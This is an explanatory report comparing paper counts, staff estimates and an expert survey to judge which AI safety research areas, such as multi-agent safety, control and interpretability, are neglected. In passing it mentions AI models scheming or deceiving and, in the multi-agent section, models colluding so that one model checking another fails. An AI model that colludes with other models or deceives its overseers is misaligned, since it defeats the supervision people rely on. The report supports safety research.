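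If the premises hold, a low count can be strong evidence. Suppose that every doubling of the work in an area does about the same amount of good, which is a simple way to model diminishing returns. The value of one more project is then proportional to the good done by a doubling, divided by the amount of existing work. Silva and Oduro counted 761 papers on interpretability and 19 on multi-agent safety, a ratio of 40 to one. By those counts, the next project should go to multi-agent safety unless doubling the work on interpretability would do over 40 times as much good as doubling the work on multi-agent safety. The AI Safety Research Tracker's ratio is only 15 to one, so its data support the argument less strongly. The argument also fails for areas so small that a lone project has nothing to build on.

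An area may have few papers because researchers found it hard to make progress and gave up, not because they overlooked it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was long a leading proponent of theoretical work on agent foundations. According to Delaney and colleagues, it moved away from the area after becoming "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would produce significant results in time.

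### Do papers track effort?

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" (improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs, mostly through further training) and that 10 to 50 work on unlearning. Yet its 2025 review lists 18 outputs under the two headings named after iterative alignment and 18 for unlearning. The lists are selective, but unlearning has at least ten times as many listed outputs per person. Most people working on iterative alignment are on training teams at AI companies, where publishing is probably not a priority.

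Interpretability is easier to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that it suits universities, because researchers don't need the largest models and the results make good papers. Its lead in the conference counts may therefore exaggerate how much more effort goes into it than into other areas.

Staff numbers are a partial check on paper counts. About 620 people worked at active organisations doing technical safety research, according to one estimate from September 2025. The table compares that estimate with three paper counts: Delaney and colleagues' count for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the Tracker's count for three conferences, and Silva and Oduro's count for ten conferences.

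| Area | Company papers (of 80) | Three conferences (of 2,328) | Ten conferences (of 2,182) | Staff (of about 620) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 | 657 | 761 | 122 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 9 | 55 | 11 | 100 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 | 19 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | – | 34 | 14 | – |
| Agent foundations | 2 or fewer | 27 | 37 | 8 |
| Control | 0 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
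| Model organisms | 1 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Biorisk | – | 3 | 1 | – |

The company and staff figures for evaluations cover all kinds of safety evaluation, not just tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluations account for 16% of the staff, all at the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. By contrast, the three areas for evaluation and auditing together account for only 5% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's census.

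The staff figures also have problems. The estimate assigns each organisation to one area, so it counts all 40 people it lists at Anthropic as interpretability researchers. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which works on interpretability. The estimate also lists one organisation twice and omits academics who do safety research outside safety organisations.

### What do experts think is worth funding?

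Counts of papers or staff can't show whether an area is important or tractable. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers about both. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 people, mainly researchers who had written key papers in those areas. Fifty-three took part, and each rated only the areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5.

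The researchers defined importance as how strongly raters agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They defined tractability as how strongly raters agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. The table shows some of the 76 areas that had enough ratings to rank.

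| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| 3 | Evaluations for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.4 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.3 | 6–7 |
| 11 | Safety in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.6 | 7 |
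| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 7–8 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.8 | 11 |
| 60 | Interpretability: features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 | 6–7 |
| 65 | Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.8 | 4 |

The tractability question is close to what a funder needs to know, because it is about the next $10 million rather than the value of the whole area. But very few people answered it for any one area. If one of the three people who rated the importance of weapons evaluations had scored it one point lower, that area would have dropped from second to fifth. People also rated their own specialities, which may have raised the scores of areas with enthusiastic researchers.

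O'Brien and colleagues conclude that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are "undercapitalized", but their direct evidence is thin. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such approaches, only five named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle.

An important area can still be a bad choice for a small funder. In the survey, access control and interface hardening, which protect AI systems against unauthorised use, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Work like this may need far more than $10 million. Neither conference census has an area for it, so their counts can't show whether it is neglected.

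The respondents answered between December 2024 and March 2025, and priorities may have changed since. Evaluation, at least, is still prominent in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has separate sections on assessing the risk of losing control of AI and on secure infrastructure for evaluations.

### Which low counts hold up?

Multi-agent safety, control and model organisms are small in all three paper counts. The two conference censuses cover many of the same abstracts, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A useful test is to work out how many papers a census must have missed for an area not to be small.

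Silva and Oduro would have to have missed about 95 multi-agent safety papers, five times as many as they found, for the area to make up even 5% of the safety papers in their census. Some work is certainly missing from the counts. Researchers also study the subject under the name "cooperative AI", and the company count omits Google DeepMind's work on games between agents. The staff estimate leaves out the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports such research and has senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on its board. The area is therefore larger than the counts suggest, but probably not large.

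There are good reasons to think multi-agent safety matters. Delaney and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when unpredictable interactions between trading algorithms helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. They also cite signs that simple pricing algorithms have colluded over fuel prices. Collusion could undermine other safety research, because many plans for supervising AI rely on one model to check another.

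The survey supports this view, although the experts favoured practical work on testing and securing groups of agents over the more theoretical subject of mechanism design and communication between agents, which came 64th. Several of the survey's authors work at the think tank that published Delaney and colleagues' study, which had already named multi-agent safety as a gap. But the ratings came from other researchers, so they are still a useful second source of evidence.

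The low count for model organisms is much less reliable. Another 19 papers would bring the area to 1% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Researchers usually build a model organism to study something else, such as deception or whether training removes a harmful behavior, so a census that assigns each paper one main area could easily have counted 19 such papers under other areas. Companies have also taken up the subject since 2024.

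Control is a different case because it is so new. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control research. By the following year, according to O'Brien and colleagues, Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute had endorsed the approach, and several philanthropic funders had supported Redwood Research, the group that developed it. A low paper count in an idea's early years doesn't show that people are ignoring it, though nearly all the control staff in the 2025 estimate worked at Redwood.

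### Catastrophic risks

Silva and Oduro counted 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk. That count is a useful guide to what the conferences publish under those headings, but it is weak evidence that few people work on catastrophic risks.

Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on dangerous capabilities in six years. Arb's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety found more in a single year. Its *Evals* page lists 13 papers on whether models can act autonomously and six on whether they have dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. Much research in the large areas also addresses the same risks. For example, a better way to detect lies inside a model could help prevent a catastrophe even if it isn't labelled as research on scheming.

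Yet the experts ranked evaluations for weapons risks and deception second and third. An area can deserve more staff and papers even if it already has more than a conference count suggests.

### Robustness, safety by design and deployed products

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's broader collection gives little support to Toner and Acharya's suspicion that adversarial examples had crowded out other robustness problems. It has 470 labels for changing conditions and 314 for adversarial attacks, so research on changing conditions is not short of papers. It could still need better ones, since Delaney and colleagues describe recognising when a model is in an unusual situation as an unsolved problem.

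The argument for safety by design is that current testing mostly means looking for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it. Tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, so theoretical reasons for confidence, such as formal proofs, would be better. The three companies had published only two papers on safety by design, but the British government has a £59 million programme on it. An area with few company papers can therefore still have substantial support elsewhere.

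Experts disagree about whether more money would help. In the expert survey, the area that most divided its raters was "building verifiable and robust AI architectures". Its 12 tractability ratings had a variance of 2.97, compared with about 4 if half the raters had answered 1 and half 5. People who think the approach is feasible can reasonably call it neglected, while those who don't will see its low paper count as sensible.

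In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues argue that lawsuits are an early warning of harms that need more study. They cite lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although AI products widely use both, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

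The last finding may come from their search terms, which for behavioural risks were variants of "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking". These terms could miss a paper on people who fall in love with a chatbot and pick up one on reward hacking that has nothing to do with users. Their data also cover only five companies and six universities, so they leave out most research by hospitals and law schools.

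Another reply is that companies monitor their products without publishing what they learn. That would be a good answer to a complaint only about effort, but Strauss and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check the products and learn from their failures, and private research doesn't help with that. Counting published papers is therefore a reasonable way to assess a claim that public knowledge is missing.

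### Is racial harm a gap in safety research?

Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Six mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one covers an interpretability method that can help analyse bias in image generators, and the other covers what Indigenous thought implies for controlling advanced AI. None of the 2,182 papers names Black or African-diaspora communities.

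Silva and Oduro criticize the narrow definition by drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity. They think the definition does something similar when it determines whose harm counts as catastrophe. Their examples of harm include a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care.

One objection is that the study's definition produced the result, since its rules classify most research on racial bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro try to address this with three measures: how often safety papers mention race, the vocabulary that abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused research appears.

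The count of safety papers that mention race is not really independent of the definition of safety, which determines which papers are included. None of the 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations treats race as a substantial topic, which is somewhat stronger evidence of neglect because that area explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs. Even so, a paper mainly about racial bias might have been classified under ethics.

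The papers' vocabulary is better evidence. All but three of the 254 race-focused papers describe the harm without safety terms. This includes some papers on safety methods, which found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. However, the language model that assessed the vocabulary was given each paper's class along with its abstract, which could have influenced the assessment.

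The publication venues depend least on judgement. The four machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the corpus but only 30 of the 254 race-focused papers (12%). Another 85 appeared at language-processing conferences, and the rest at the three ethics conferences. Silva and Oduro didn't code papers in the reliability and general machine learning classes for race, so they may have missed some technical work, such as studies of face recognition errors.

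The venues and vocabulary show fairly convincingly that research on racial harm is separate from safety research, but not that it gets little effort. The 254 papers are 13 times as many as the same census found on multi-agent safety. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. Roughly 79 of the race-focused papers study language models or other generative AI, and their yearly number rose from one to 37.

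A defender of the narrow definition could therefore reply that ethics researchers already study racial harm and that the label doesn't matter. Silva and Oduro think it does, because most companies' safety policies set no level of racial disparity at which the company must act. If they are right, research on racial harm has less influence when it is labelled ethics than it would if it were labelled safety. A paper count can't test this, because it doesn't show how companies use research. Silva and Oduro also warn against absorbing this research into safety "on safety's existing terms", so they want more than additional safety papers about race.

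The expert survey can't settle the question either. O'Brien and colleagues excluded all six of their fairness areas because none had enough ratings. The shortage of ratings probably reflects who responded, since 84% of those who gave their background worked in machine learning or computer science. It doesn't show that experts considered fairness unimportant.

### Does interpretability have enough?

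Interpretability has the most papers in both conference censuses, but the label covers research with very different prospects. In the expert survey, validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th and was among the five areas with the strongest agreement. Analysing features and circuits, the components inside a model and the connections between them, ranked 60th and drew the second-strongest disagreement. Interpretability could therefore have too much of one kind of work and too little of another, and we could not see this from the total of 761 papers.

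Some researchers have already changed direction. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* describes using simple tools on specific safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The review also lists an update from Google DeepMind, which gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after negative results on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into readable parts.

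In early 2025, the training programme MATS, which then had about 80 fellows, chose to reduce the share of its projects on interpretability and increase the share on evaluations, oversight and control. The choice was based on where the next trainees would be most useful, and it doesn't imply that the field has enough interpretability research.

A high paper count reveals little about progress. Researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, but *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness among the challenges that nobody has fully solved. Even so, it may be a poor use of the next $10 million, since the four experts who rated robustness to adversarial perturbations gave it low scores for both importance and tractability.

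According to the same article, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If so, even alignment training falls short, though it has hundreds of papers and probably more staff than any other area. Safety research as a whole is also small. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five leading companies it compares, so even the largest area could be too small for the problem it addresses.
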